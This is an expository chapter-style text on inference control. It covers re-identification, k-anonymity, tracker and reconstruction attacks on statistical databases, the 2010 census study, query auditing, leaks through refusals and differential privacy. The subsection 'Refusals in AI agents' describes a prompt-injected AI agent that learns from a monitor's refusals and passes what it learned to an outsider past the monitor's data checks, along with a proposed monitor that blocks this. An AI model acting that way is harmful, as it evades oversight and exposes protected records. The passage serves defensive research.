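Keeping the link in its own table assumes that one designer controls all the tables. When two organisations publish datasets about the same people, perhaps nobody has compared the columns. Removing the names from a medical file is an attempt to control a data association, since it leaves the diagnoses readable and hides whose they are. But a user may be able to restore the link by matching details that the file shares with another dataset. *Inference Control*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, opens by comparing the claim that firms can easily anonymise sensitive personal data with the tobacco industry's denials about cancer.

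Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, demonstrated the problem in the 1990s with records of hospital visits by Massachusetts state employees. The state's insurance body had removed the names but kept each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney paid 20 dollars for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three details along with names. Six voters shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so she could identify his medical records.

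In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth is unique for 87% of the US population. Philippe Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006), obtained lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000.

Sex, birth date and ZIP code together are often enough to single out one person. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and about 80 years of birth make 58,400 combinations. If a ZIP code has *n* residents spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 84% for 10,000 residents and 60% for 30,000. Real ages are not spread evenly, so the true figures differ, but the chance still falls as the ZIP code's population grows.

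A record that matches only one person on an incomplete list may still belong to someone else. Daniel Barth-Jones objected in 2012 that the Cambridge voter list had about 54,000 names in a city of nearly 100,000 people. Another man with Weld's three details could have been missing from the list because he was not registered to vote, so the match alone did not prove that the records were Weld's. News reports of the governor's collapse and hospital treatment helped to confirm it. *Estimating the Success of Re-identifications in Incomplete Datasets Using Generative Models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) addresses this objection with a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct when the dataset covers only some of the population. The paper estimates that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

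Sweeney's proposed defence, *k*-anonymity, applies to what she calls quasi-identifiers, details that also appear in outside sources. A release is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least *k* rows. The publisher achieves this by making details less precise or removing rows. The following release is 3-anonymous for the first three columns.

| ZIP code | Year of birth | Sex | Diagnosis |
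|---|---|---|---|
| 0213* | 1945 | M | heart disease |
| 0213* | 1945 | M | heart disease |
| 0213* | 1945 | M | heart disease |
| 0214* | 1962 | F | asthma |
| 0214* | 1962 | F | diabetes |
| 0214* | 1962 | F | migraine |

Someone with a voter list can't tell which of the last three rows belongs to a woman born in 1962, but he can tell that a man in the first group has heart disease, because all three rows in that group list it. *l-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues, 2006) describes this weakness and proposes that the sensitive values within each group be diverse. Outside knowledge can also narrow the possibilities within a group. An acquaintance who knows that the woman has neither asthma nor migraine learns that she has diabetes.

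The publisher also has to guess which columns outsiders can match. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that film ratings can work as quasi-identifiers. In a dataset Netflix released, eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

Two releases can together reveal a person's diagnosis even if each is k-anonymous. Suppose the woman also attended a second hospital for the same condition, and its release puts her in a group with diabetes, a fracture and influenza. Only diabetes appears in both groups, so anyone who can place her in both learns her diagnosis. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) analysed such cases in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*. Each hospital checked its own release correctly, but no reference monitor checks the join of the two published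 files.

### Compilations in law

Courts and governments have had to decide whether a collection can be secret when its parts are not. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author said he had relied on unclassified sources. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, partly because the article combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. The government abandoned the case that September, after a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information.

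Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets the rules for classifying US national security information. It allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. Quantity alone is therefore not a sufficient reason, and the order gives no numerical threshold. An official who classifies the troop list under this rule has to identify what the list reveals, which is close to what Lunt asked of database designers.

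Privacy law has a version of cardinal aggregation called the mosaic theory. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, but following a car on a single trip along public roads is not a search. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that tracking a car by GPS for four weeks was a search, because the whole pattern of a person's movements reveals much more than any single trip. The Supreme Court upheld the outcome in 2012 on the narrower ground that the police had physically attached a tracking device to the car.

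*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone company records of the masts that a robbery suspect's mobile phone had connected to. The government had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days without the warrant that a search normally requires. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining such records was a search, reasoning that they amounted to an all-encompassing record of the holder's whereabouts. It held that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search, and declined to decide whether the government could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

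Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that the Court had not explained why fewer than seven days might be acceptable, or how to set thresholds for other data such as browsing histories. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had raised similar difficulties in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). He argued that an officer could not know whether the next step needed a warrant until courts settled how long surveillance must last and which kinds of surveillance to add together. Kerr concluded that courts should reject the theory.

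In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts held that police had not conducted a search by using four cameras that read licence plates at the ends of two bridges. It accepted the theory that enough cameras in enough places would amount to a search, but could not say how detailed a picture of someone's movements they would have to produce.

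## Recovering one person's record from permitted totals

In the cases so far, a user could read the items he combined. A statistical database instead answers questions about groups, such as how many patients over 60 have diabetes or the total cost of their treatment, without showing any single record. Some of these databases store only statistics. Others, as InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* explains, hold full records for their regular users and give a separate set of users only counts and averages.

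Denning and Schlorer warn in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that a statistic keeps small traces of the data behind it, and that a user who compares enough statistics can work out one person's data.

### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose a research institute lets outside analysts query the table below. They may select staff by sex, department and year of joining, and they receive counts and salary totals (in thousands of dollars) but never see individual rows.

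| Name | Sex | Department | Joined | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | F | Chemistry | 2009 | 72 |
| Boyd | M | Chemistry | 2018 | 65 |
| Cruz | F | Physics | 2012 | 88 |
| Diaz | M | Physics | 2016 | 70 |
| Evans | M | Physics | 2021 | 61 |
| Frost | F | Biology | 2019 | 58 |
| Gupta | M | Biology | 2008 | 77 |
| Hale | F | Chemistry | 2022 | 54 |
| Ito | M | Chemistry | 2011 | 69 |
| Jonas | M | Biology | 2014 | 63 |

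An analyst knows that Cruz is a woman who works in Physics. He asks how many women work in Physics and what they earn in total. The answers are 1 and 88, so her salary is 88. Refusing any query whose query set, the group of records it selects, has fewer than *k* members does not prevent this. With *k* = 2, the system refuses both questions, but the analyst can still ask for the total of all ten salaries, which is 677, and the total for everyone except women in Physics, which is 589, and subtract to get 88.

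The system therefore has to refuse very large groups too. If the table has *n* records, it answers only when the query set has between *k* and *n* − *k* records, here between 2 and 8. This check, which ignores earlier queries, refuses both the query about ten people and the one about nine.

Jan Schlörer, then working on medical data, found a way round the rule, which *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) explains and extends. The analyst splits his description of Cruz into two parts, "woman" and "in Physics". He asks for the total salary of all women (four people, 272) and of women outside Physics (three people, 184). The system permits both queries, and the difference is again 88. The description "women outside Physics" is called an individual tracker because it helps to track down one person. The analyst needs a new tracker for each target and must know enough about the target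 to build it.

### The general tracker

Denning and colleagues showed that a single description can do this work for the whole table, without any knowledge of the people in it. A general tracker *T* is any description that selects between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records, so here between 4 and 6. The analyst chooses "joined before 2015", which selects five people. He doesn't know when Cruz joined and has no need to. For a group *C* that is too small for the system to answer, he calculates

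q(*C*) = q(*C* or *T*) + q(*C* or not *T*) − q(*T*) − q(not *T*)

where q is a count or a sum. With "women in Physics" as *C*, he sends four queries.

| Query | People selected | Count | Total salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in Physics, or joined before 2015 | Adler, Cruz, Gupta, Ito, Jonas | 5 | 369 |
| Women in Physics, or joined in 2015 or later | Boyd, Cruz, Diaz, Evans, Frost, Hale | 6 | 396 |
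| Joined before 2015 | Adler, Cruz, Gupta, Ito, Jonas | 5 | 369 |
| Joined in 2015 or later | Boyd, Diaz, Evans, Frost, Hale | 5 | 308 |

All four groups have between 2 and 8 members, so the system answers every query. The counts give 5 + 6 − 5 − 5 = 1, which confirms that Physics has only one woman. The salary totals give 369 + 396 − 369 − 308 = 88, which is her salary.

The first two queries cover everybody in *C* twice and everybody else once, and the last two cover everybody once, so subtracting leaves the total for *C*. The size rule can't block any of the queries. *C* has fewer than *k* members, so adding it to a group of at most *n* − 2*k* people gives a group smaller than *n* − *k*. If *C* is too large, the analyst applies the formula to the few people outside *C* and subtracts the result from the total for everyone.

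He can also reuse the last two answers and, with two more queries, find that Frost, the only woman in Biology, earns 58.

Trackers are easy to find. Denning and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the table has at least 4*k* records and the database can tell apart at least 2*k* + 1 classes of people. Schlörer calculated that if the values in each column are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are trackers, so an analyst can find one by guessing. Real people also differ enough for individual trackers to work. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten characteristics distinguished 98% of the records. Denning and colleagues note that, ironically, the same variety makes a database useful for statistics.

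A stricter limit doesn't prevent the disclosure. With *k* = 3, no general tracker exists, because it would have to contain at least six people and at most four, but the system still answers the queries about the four women and the three women outside Physics. With *k* = 4, the system refuses the query about the three women. The analyst then adds the two men in Biology to both groups. The six people earn 412 in total and the five earn 324, so the difference is still 88.

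With *k* = 5, the system answers only queries about exactly five people. The analyst can send six queries about the same six people, each leaving out a different person. Each person appears in five of the six groups, so the answers add up to five times the six-person total of 412, or 2,060. He divides by five and subtracts 324, the answer for the group without Cruz, to get Cruz's value of 88. With any higher *k*, the system refuses every query.

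Denning and colleagues reached the same conclusion for databases in general: severe limits on group size can ruin a database as a source of statistics and still fail to protect individual records. They argue that no one can have both complete secrecy for individuals and exact statistics for arbitrary groups. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) attributes the problem to access control mechanisms, which don't track the information already given out. Query auditing, which checks each new query against past answers, could detect that the total for women outside Physics would complete a subtraction that reveals one person's record. The other option is to stop giving exact answers.

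### How much error is enough

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how inexact the answers must be to protect privacy. They represent a database as a list of *n* bits, for example with a 1 for each patient who has a certain disease and a 0 for each who does not. An attacker can pick any subset of the patients and ask how many of them have the disease. Each answer may be off by at most *E*. The attacker tries to build a list that matches the true one almost everywhere.

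Suppose first that the attacker has unlimited time. He asks about all 2ⁿ subsets of patients, then searches for a list whose counts are all within *E* of the answers. The search must succeed, since the true list fits. Any list that fits is wrong about at most 4*E* patients. The patients who have the disease but whom his list shows as healthy form one of the subsets he asked about. The true count for this subset is its full size, and the count from his list is zero. Both are within *E* of the same answer, so the subset has at most 2*E* members. The same argument applies to healthy patients whom he lists as ill.

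With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 100 in the answers, the attacker would get at least 96% of the patients right. Protecting against this attack requires errors proportional to the size of the database, which would make most answers useless. But the attack needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ queries, which nobody can send, so this result alone does not threaten a real system.

The second result concerns an attacker with realistic resources. He asks about roughly *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen subsets. He then assigns each patient an unknown *x* between 0 and 1 and requires the *x*'s in each subset to add up to within *E* of the answer he received. These requirements form a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that computers can solve efficiently even with many unknowns. He solves it and rounds each *x* to 0 or 1. Dinur and Nissim prove that if *E* grows more slowly than √*n*, he almost certainly gets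 all the patients right except for a share that shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

The search allows fractions because restricting it to 0s and 1s could make it impossibly long. The threshold of √*n* arises because mistakes only partly cancel. If a candidate list is wrong about a fixed share of the patients, some of its mistakes raise the count for a random subset and others lower it. Like heads and tails in a long run of coin tosses, they rarely balance exactly, and the typical gap is of the order of √*n*. Errors in the answers that are much smaller than this can't hide the gap, so the candidate can be ruled out. For 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100, or 1% of the database, and for a million it is 1,000, or 0.1%.

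The proof holds however the system chooses its errors, whether or not it keeps a history, and whatever checks it applies before answering. A size limit doesn't prevent the attack, because a random subset contains about half the database. Any system that answers that many arbitrary queries with errors well below √*n* reveals nearly the whole column. Its operator can prevent this only by making the errors larger or answering fewer queries. Dwork and Nissim explored the second option in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, observing that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to answer fewer queries than there are records, and so to add less noise.

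Reconstruction may still be possible when users can't name arbitrary subsets of people and instead choose by age or postcode, or read tables that somebody else designed. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) extends the method to more ordinary statistics, such as how a disease relates to postcode, age and gender. Each published figure still gives an approximate linear equation in the secret values, and an attacker can solve the equations together.

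### A commercial query system

Diffix, made by the company Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a dataset and adds random error to each answer. To stop analysts from averaging the error away by repeating a question, its designers made the error depend on the text of the query and the data it selects. They also suppressed small counts and restricted mathematical operators, which an analyst might use to phrase one question in many ways. Between December 2017 and May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to 5,000 dollars for successful attacks and gave researchers access to five datasets.

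Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked Diffix with the method from 2003. They needed random subsets of users, but Diffix had no command for selecting them. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) recounts that they combined functions Diffix permitted into hash functions, which scramble a value into something that looks random, and used these to select sets of users that were random enough for the attack. They then solved the linear program and recovered every user's secret attribute with perfect accuracy.

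The defences dealt with repetition and small groups. The attack used large groups and a different question each time.

*Diffix Elm* (2022) documents a later version that no longer lets the analyst specify which people an answer may include. The document still describes a possible reconstruction attack that uses a text column whose characters are largely random, such as a randomly assigned identifier. An analyst could select people by single characters of the identifier, and the resulting groups would again be close to random. The analyst would have to know everyone's identifier beforehand, so the restriction makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

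### The 2010 US census

A statistical agency that publishes tables instead of answering queries may publish so many that they contain the answers an attacker would have sought with a tracker. The 2010 US census covered 308,745,538 people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Many described a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses, and some blocks have one resident.

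To protect these data, the Bureau swapped the records of some households between locations before making any tables. Its rules also limited the release of individual records to a 10% sample, with no area smaller than 100,000 people, but allowed tables of the swapped data for every block. The rules were based on the assumption that totals reveal less than records do.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Census Bureau, tries to rebuild each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. For a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with only one resident, this can be done by hand. Three tables show that the resident is White, that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and that he is not Hispanic, although no single table gives all of these facts.

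For larger blocks, the team treated every published count as an equation. The unknowns are the numbers of people of each type, such as non-Hispanic White men aged 67 to 69. Each count is the sum of some of these unknowns, and a solver searches for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations. In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, exactly one set of records fits. Two tables fix the number of men and women in each of 38 age groups in every block, so only race, ethnicity and exact age within a group can remain uncertain.

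An attacker also needs to know whether he has found the true records or just one of many possible sets. Abowd and colleagues calculated how far any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they could not differ at all when ages were grouped. In any solution for the whole country, at most 20.1% of the records could be wrong. The calculation uses only public data, so outsiders can repeat it. The number of people in fully determined blocks grows as tables accumulate. It was 82.9 million with 32 sets of tables, and the last two sets added 14.3 million.

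These figures are for the swapped file. The team then compared the reconstruction with the original, pre-swapping responses and found that 91.9% of the records agreed when ages were grouped and 46.6% when ages had to match exactly.

### Attaching names

A reconstructed record has no name. To learn whose race and ethnicity it gives, the attacker has to link it by block, sex and age to a file with names. Abowd and colleagues simulated this with two files. The first, compiled from four commercial databases of the period, had 286.7 million usable records. The team linked 166.1 million, and for 68.5 million of those the race and ethnicity matched what the person had told the census. The second represented an attacker with excellent information and held names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself. The team linked 267.8 million of its 276 million people and got the race and ethnicity right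 for 208.5 million. An earlier version of the attack had produced about 179 million correct matches with such data, and much of the criticism uses that figure.

Critics replied that most of these matches could be made without an attack. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared the Bureau's work to a clinical trial without a control group, and used a simulation to argue that chance would produce most of the matches. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made the same argument with actual 2010 data. Many blocks are fairly uniform, so guessing that each resident belongs to the block's largest group will usually be right. Francis called his demonstration a "non-attack" because it only drew the kind of inference that census data are supposed to allow.

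The Bureau's newer figures support this. With the commercial file, guessing that each person had the most common race and ethnicity in their block produced 76.3 million correct matches, more than the reconstruction did. With the better file, guessing produced 205.1 million and the reconstruction produced 208.5 million.

The other criticism was that the reconstruction is not unique. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each gives people different identities. In *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), he and Steven Ruggles describe a block with ten women aged 22 to 24, all non-Hispanic White. The reconstruction produces ten identical records, so an attacker can attach any of the ten names to any of them.

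The calculation of how far solutions can differ answers the first part of this objection for 97 million people, because their blocks have only one solution. It doesn't address the example of the ten women. An attacker who attaches the wrong name to one of their records still gets the race right, and the Bureau's method counts that as a success, though he could have learned the same thing from the other nine.

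Abowd and colleagues accept that a correct match is not a breach if the attacker could have made the same inference had the person never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's race with confidence, whether or not she filled in the form. The total number of correct matches includes both guesses like this and real leaks. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025), an outside analysis of the Bureau's methods, classifies a reconstruction's success rate as a measure of absolute risk, meaning how certain an attacker can be, regardless of why.

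To isolate the leaks, the Bureau's team looked at people who differed from their block's most common race or ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age group in the block, and lived in a block with only one solution. If such a person had not answered, the tables would contain no record to link to. The table below shows the share of links that gave the correct race and ethnicity, for everyone and for this exposed group.

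| Basis for the inference | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, census file | Exposed group, commercial file | Exposed group, census file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The second row must be near zero for the exposed group, because that group consists of people for whom that guess is wrong. The third row is a fairer comparison, and the gap of about 75 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. This is good evidence that the tables revealed individual answers.

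The exposed group is far smaller than the headline totals, with about 3.4 million members, or roughly 1% of the population. Even with the census file, the team linked only 2.4 million of them, because swapping had left the others without a matching record. The team also used confidential responses to decide who was in the group. For the commercial file, it counted only people whom the file placed in the right block, and an outside attacker could not have known who those people were. Only 106.3 million of the commercial file's 286.7 million usable records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group.

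Ruggles doubts that anybody would bother, since a private investigator who noticed that most of the reconstructed data were wrong would give up. This objection is fair for exact ages, fewer than half of which were right, but less convincing for age groups, because the investigator can calculate which blocks have only one solution and ignore the rest. Race may not seem very sensitive, but Abowd and colleagues point out that the published tables also cover households. They say a larger attack might reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, though they did not attempt one.

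For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system that adds noise to the statistics under a standard called differential privacy. When the team ran that system on the 2010 data, an attacker was correct for 22% of the exposed people he linked, close to the rate for random guessing. With half of all housing units swapped instead, he would still have been correct for 76% of the exposed people he linked, and most of the published statistics would have been far less accurate than under the new system.

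## Deciding each query from the queries already answered

If a database checks each query on its own, an analyst can combine exact totals to work out one person's salary. Query auditing tries to prevent this. Before answering a query, a program called the auditor determines what the analyst could deduce from the new answer combined with all the previous ones, and refuses the query if the combination would reveal a protected value.

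### Auditing totals

In 1982, Francis Chin and Gultekin Özsoyoğlu described a method for auditing totals. The auditor writes each query as a row with one column per person, entering 1 if the query includes that person and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst asks for salary totals, again in thousands of dollars, for the three-person Physics department in the staff table.

| Query | Cruz | Diaz | Evans | Total |
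|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics staff who joined before 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 158 |
| Men in Physics | 0 | 1 | 1 | 131 |
| Everyone in Physics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 219 |

The auditor answers the query about staff who joined before 2020 and the query about men. Subtracting one row from the other gives (1, 0, −1) with a total of 27, so the analyst learns that Cruz earns 27 more than Evans but can't work out anyone's salary. If he also had the total for everyone, he could subtract (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1) from (1, 1, 1) to get (0, 0, 1), which gives Evans's salary as 219 − 27 − 131 = 61. The auditor therefore refuses the query about everyone.

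For larger tables, the auditor simplifies its stored rows by adding and subtracting multiples of them, as in solving simultaneous equations. It continues until each row starts with a 1 in a column where every other row has a 0. The answers determine somebody's salary if and only if one of the simplified rows has a single non-zero entry. When an analyst tries the general tracker, an auditor using this test answers the first three of the four queries and refuses the last.

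The auditor can always allow a query whose row is a combination of rows it already holds, because the analyst could already calculate the answer. With *n* people, it can allow at most *n* − 1 rows that are not combinations of each other, since *n* of them would determine every salary. It may therefore have to store nearly *n* rows of *n* entries each, which is almost a trillion entries for a million people.

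The order of the analyst's questions also affects what he can learn. The total for the whole department is the least intrusive of the three figures and probably the most useful, but he can't have it because he asked for the other two first. The auditor also has no record of what he has learned elsewhere. If the analyst is Diaz, who knows that he earns 70, he can work out what both of his colleagues earn from the two permitted answers.

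### Yes-or-no data

The row method assumes that a salary could be any number. But many sensitive facts, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, have only two possible values, and a set of totals can then reveal more than the rows show. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example with four unknowns, which can be read as four patients A, B, C and D. Exactly one of A, B and D has the disease, exactly one of B and C has it, and exactly one of A and C has it.

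If the values could be any numbers, many solutions would fit, such as 0.2 for A and B, 0.8 for C and 0.6 for D. But a patient either has the disease or doesn't. A and B must have the same status, because each is the opposite of C. They can't both have the disease, since only one of A, B and D does. So A and B are healthy, and C and D are ill. The row method would have allowed all three queries.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, proved that checking whether totals of yes-or-no data reveal an individual's value is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. An auditor can show that a patient's status is still hidden by finding two sets of data that fit all the answers but disagree about her. Confirming a leak is harder because the auditor has to rule out every set that gives her a different status, and *n* patients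 have 2ⁿ possible sets of data. Krokhin (2008) extends the analysis to other data with a limited number of values and to other statistics. Under a conjecture about a related class of problems, each kind of query is either auditable in reasonable time or as hard as totals of yes-or-no data.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proposed a quicker test, which Shmatikov's slides explain. For each patient, the auditor lists the answered queries that include him. If every patient has a counterpart with the opposite status and the same list, nobody's status is revealed, because swapping their statuses would leave all the answers unchanged. The auditor answers a new query only if every patient would still have such a counterpart afterwards. The test can refuse safe queries, since an answer can be safe even when some patients have no counterpart.

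The test uses the patients' true statuses, and an auditor for yes-or-no data can hardly avoid using them. Any count could equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it is ill, so an auditor that had to be safe for all possible data would refuse every count.

### What a refusal reveals

If the auditor uses the true data to decide whether to answer, its refusals can reveal information. Suppose the database has told a user that the largest of three numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ is 9, and the user then asks for the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂. If it is 9, the auditor answers, because the user still can't tell which of the two is 9. If it is below 9, the auditor refuses, because the answer would show that *x*₃ is 9. Since the auditor refuses only in the second case, a user who knows how it works learns from the refusal that *x*₃ = 9.

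An attacker can do this on a large scale by dividing 9,000 people into groups of three and asking for the highest salary in each group, then for the highest among the group's first two people. If no two salaries are equal and the order within groups is random, the auditor refuses in about 1,000 of the 3,000 groups, and the attacker learns one person's exact salary from each refusal.

A refusal can reveal more than one value. In an example that Shmatikov takes from Kobbi Nissim, the user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. If it is above 5, the user can't tell which of the three it is or what the other two are. If it is exactly 5, all three must be 5. The auditor refuses only when the largest is 5, so the refusal reveals all three numbers.

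Kenthapadi reports in his doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, that attackers could have used some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data. The designers of those auditors had checked what the answers revealed but overlooked what the refusals revealed.

### Decisions that do not depend on hidden data

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a condition that rules out such leaks. An auditor is simulatable if someone who knows only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query could predict whether the auditor will refuse. The user then learns nothing about the data from a refusal, because he could have predicted it.

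A simple way to build such an auditor is to have it consider every set of data that fits the earlier answers, and refuse if the new answer would reveal a value in any of them. After answering that the maximum is 9, the auditor must allow that *x*₃ could be 9 and the other two lower, so it must always refuse to give the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂, even though the answer would be harmless in two cases out of three. The attacker with 3,000 groups gets 3,000 refusals and learns nothing from them, but an honest user loses about 2,000 safe answers.

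The condition's effect on usefulness depends on the data and the statistic. It does not reduce usefulness for salary totals, because the row method uses only the 0s and 1s of the queries, not the salaries. For yes-or-no data it removes all usefulness, since the auditor would have to refuse even the first count in case everybody in the group is ill.

That result depends partly on defining a breach as learning a value with certainty. This definition is too strict for counts, where a breach is always conceivable, and too lenient for salaries, because a user can learn a salary to within a few dollars without a breach. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also define a partial breach, in which the answers substantially change the probability that a value lies in some small interval. An auditor using this definition must start with an assumption about how the values are distributed.

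*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a different approach for totals, maxima, minima and other statistics. Its auditor computes what a user could deduce from each refusal and accounts for this in later decisions.

### Refusals in AI agents

The same leak can occur when a monitor checks an AI agent's tool calls. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) considers an agent that has read text planted by an attacker and tries to open somebody's salary record. The monitor refuses, and the agent receives no data from the record. But the refusal may reveal that the record exists and is protected, and a stated reason may reveal what kind of record it is. If the agent then mentions this in a message to an outsider, the message may pass the monitor's checks because it contains nothing from a protected file. One refusal usually reveals little, but a long series can show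 which records exist and how the organisation protects them.

Monitors that follow data from one tool call to the next miss this because a refused call returns no data to follow. Chinaei's proposed monitor, ARM, keeps each refused call in its record of the session and marks the next call as possibly influenced by it. ARM then uses the mark when deciding whether to allow later actions, such as sending a message. It can't detect whether the refusal influenced the language model, so it treats the next call as if it had been influenced. Chinaei describes this as a deliberate over-approximation that may flag harmless calls.

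In a test on three attack scenarios, ARM blocked all three, while a simpler monitor that only tracked data missed them all. Each decision took less than a millisecond. These three scenarios demonstrate the mechanism, but they don't measure how often it would interrupt honest work, where agents also run into refusals. The paper doesn't claim that ARM stops every indirect leak, such as one through the timing of actions.

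Simulatable auditing suggests a different remedy for part of the problem. If the monitor refuses every request for a record in a protected folder in the same words, the refusal doesn't reveal whether the record exists. The agent still learns that the folder is protected, and an honest user gets a less helpful error message.

### A guarantee about probabilities

Cynthia Dwork argues in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that auditing can take too much computation and that refusals can disclose data. If the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure that can always tell whether two queries form a subtraction attack. Differential privacy, which Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, requires the system to randomise its answers so that any one person's record has little effect on them. The system then does not have to judge what each combination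 of answers reveals.

An old survey technique called randomised response shows the idea. To ask about illegal behaviour, a researcher tells each participant to toss a coin in private. On tails, the participant answers truthfully. On heads, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has done the illegal thing says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore at most three times as likely from one person as from another, and it doesn't prove that the person did it. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate from the share of "yes" answers, which will be about 40% if 30% of participants have done it.

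Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the general definition. Let *M* be a randomised procedure for producing answers, and let *x* and *y* be any two databases that differ by the presence of one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*] + δ

In words, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. With δ = 0, the guarantee has no exceptions, and researchers call it ε-differential privacy. δ must be much smaller than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records, because a system that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/*n*.

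A system that always gives the same answer to the same query about the same data can't meet this definition unless its answers don't depend on the data. If two databases produce different answers, one can be changed into the other a record at a time, and at some step the answer must change. An attacker who knows all the other records could then tell whether the record changed at that step is present. So an auditor that gives exact answers or refusals can't provide the guarantee, however carefully it checks.

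For counts, the system can meet the definition by adding random noise to the true answer. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of exp(ε) with each step of 1 away from it. If the true count is 101 instead of 100, the distribution of possible answers shifts by 1, so the probability of any particular answer changes by at most a factor of exp(ε). The typical error (standard deviation) is √2/ε, or about 14 for ε = 0.1, whether the database holds a thousand patients or a million.

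### Adding up the loss

One noisy count hides each person well, but an analyst who asks for the same count 100 times, with fresh noise added each time, can average the answers to get a typical error of 1.4. Storing the first answer and returning it for each repeat doesn't prevent this, because the analyst can reword the question.

Composition theorems describe how much protection remains after several answers. Under basic composition, the values of ε and δ add. If one answer can change a probability by a factor of up to exp(ε₁), and a second answer with independent noise by up to exp(ε₂), the two together can change it by at most exp(ε₁) · exp(ε₂) = exp(ε₁ + ε₂). For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 10.

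This is the worst case, in which every answer points in the same direction. Usually some answers make it look slightly more likely that a person is in the data and others slightly less likely, so their effects partly cancel. Advanced composition uses this. For *k* queries, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, it allows the combination to exceed the bound with a small extra probability δ′ and gives

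ε′ = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(exp(ε) − 1)

with a total allowance of *k*δ + δ′. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the terms are 5.26 and 1.05, so ε′ is about 6.3 instead of 10. For 1,000 queries, it is about 27 instead of 100. With fewer than 35 such queries, basic composition gives the lower figure, so a system can calculate both and use the better one.

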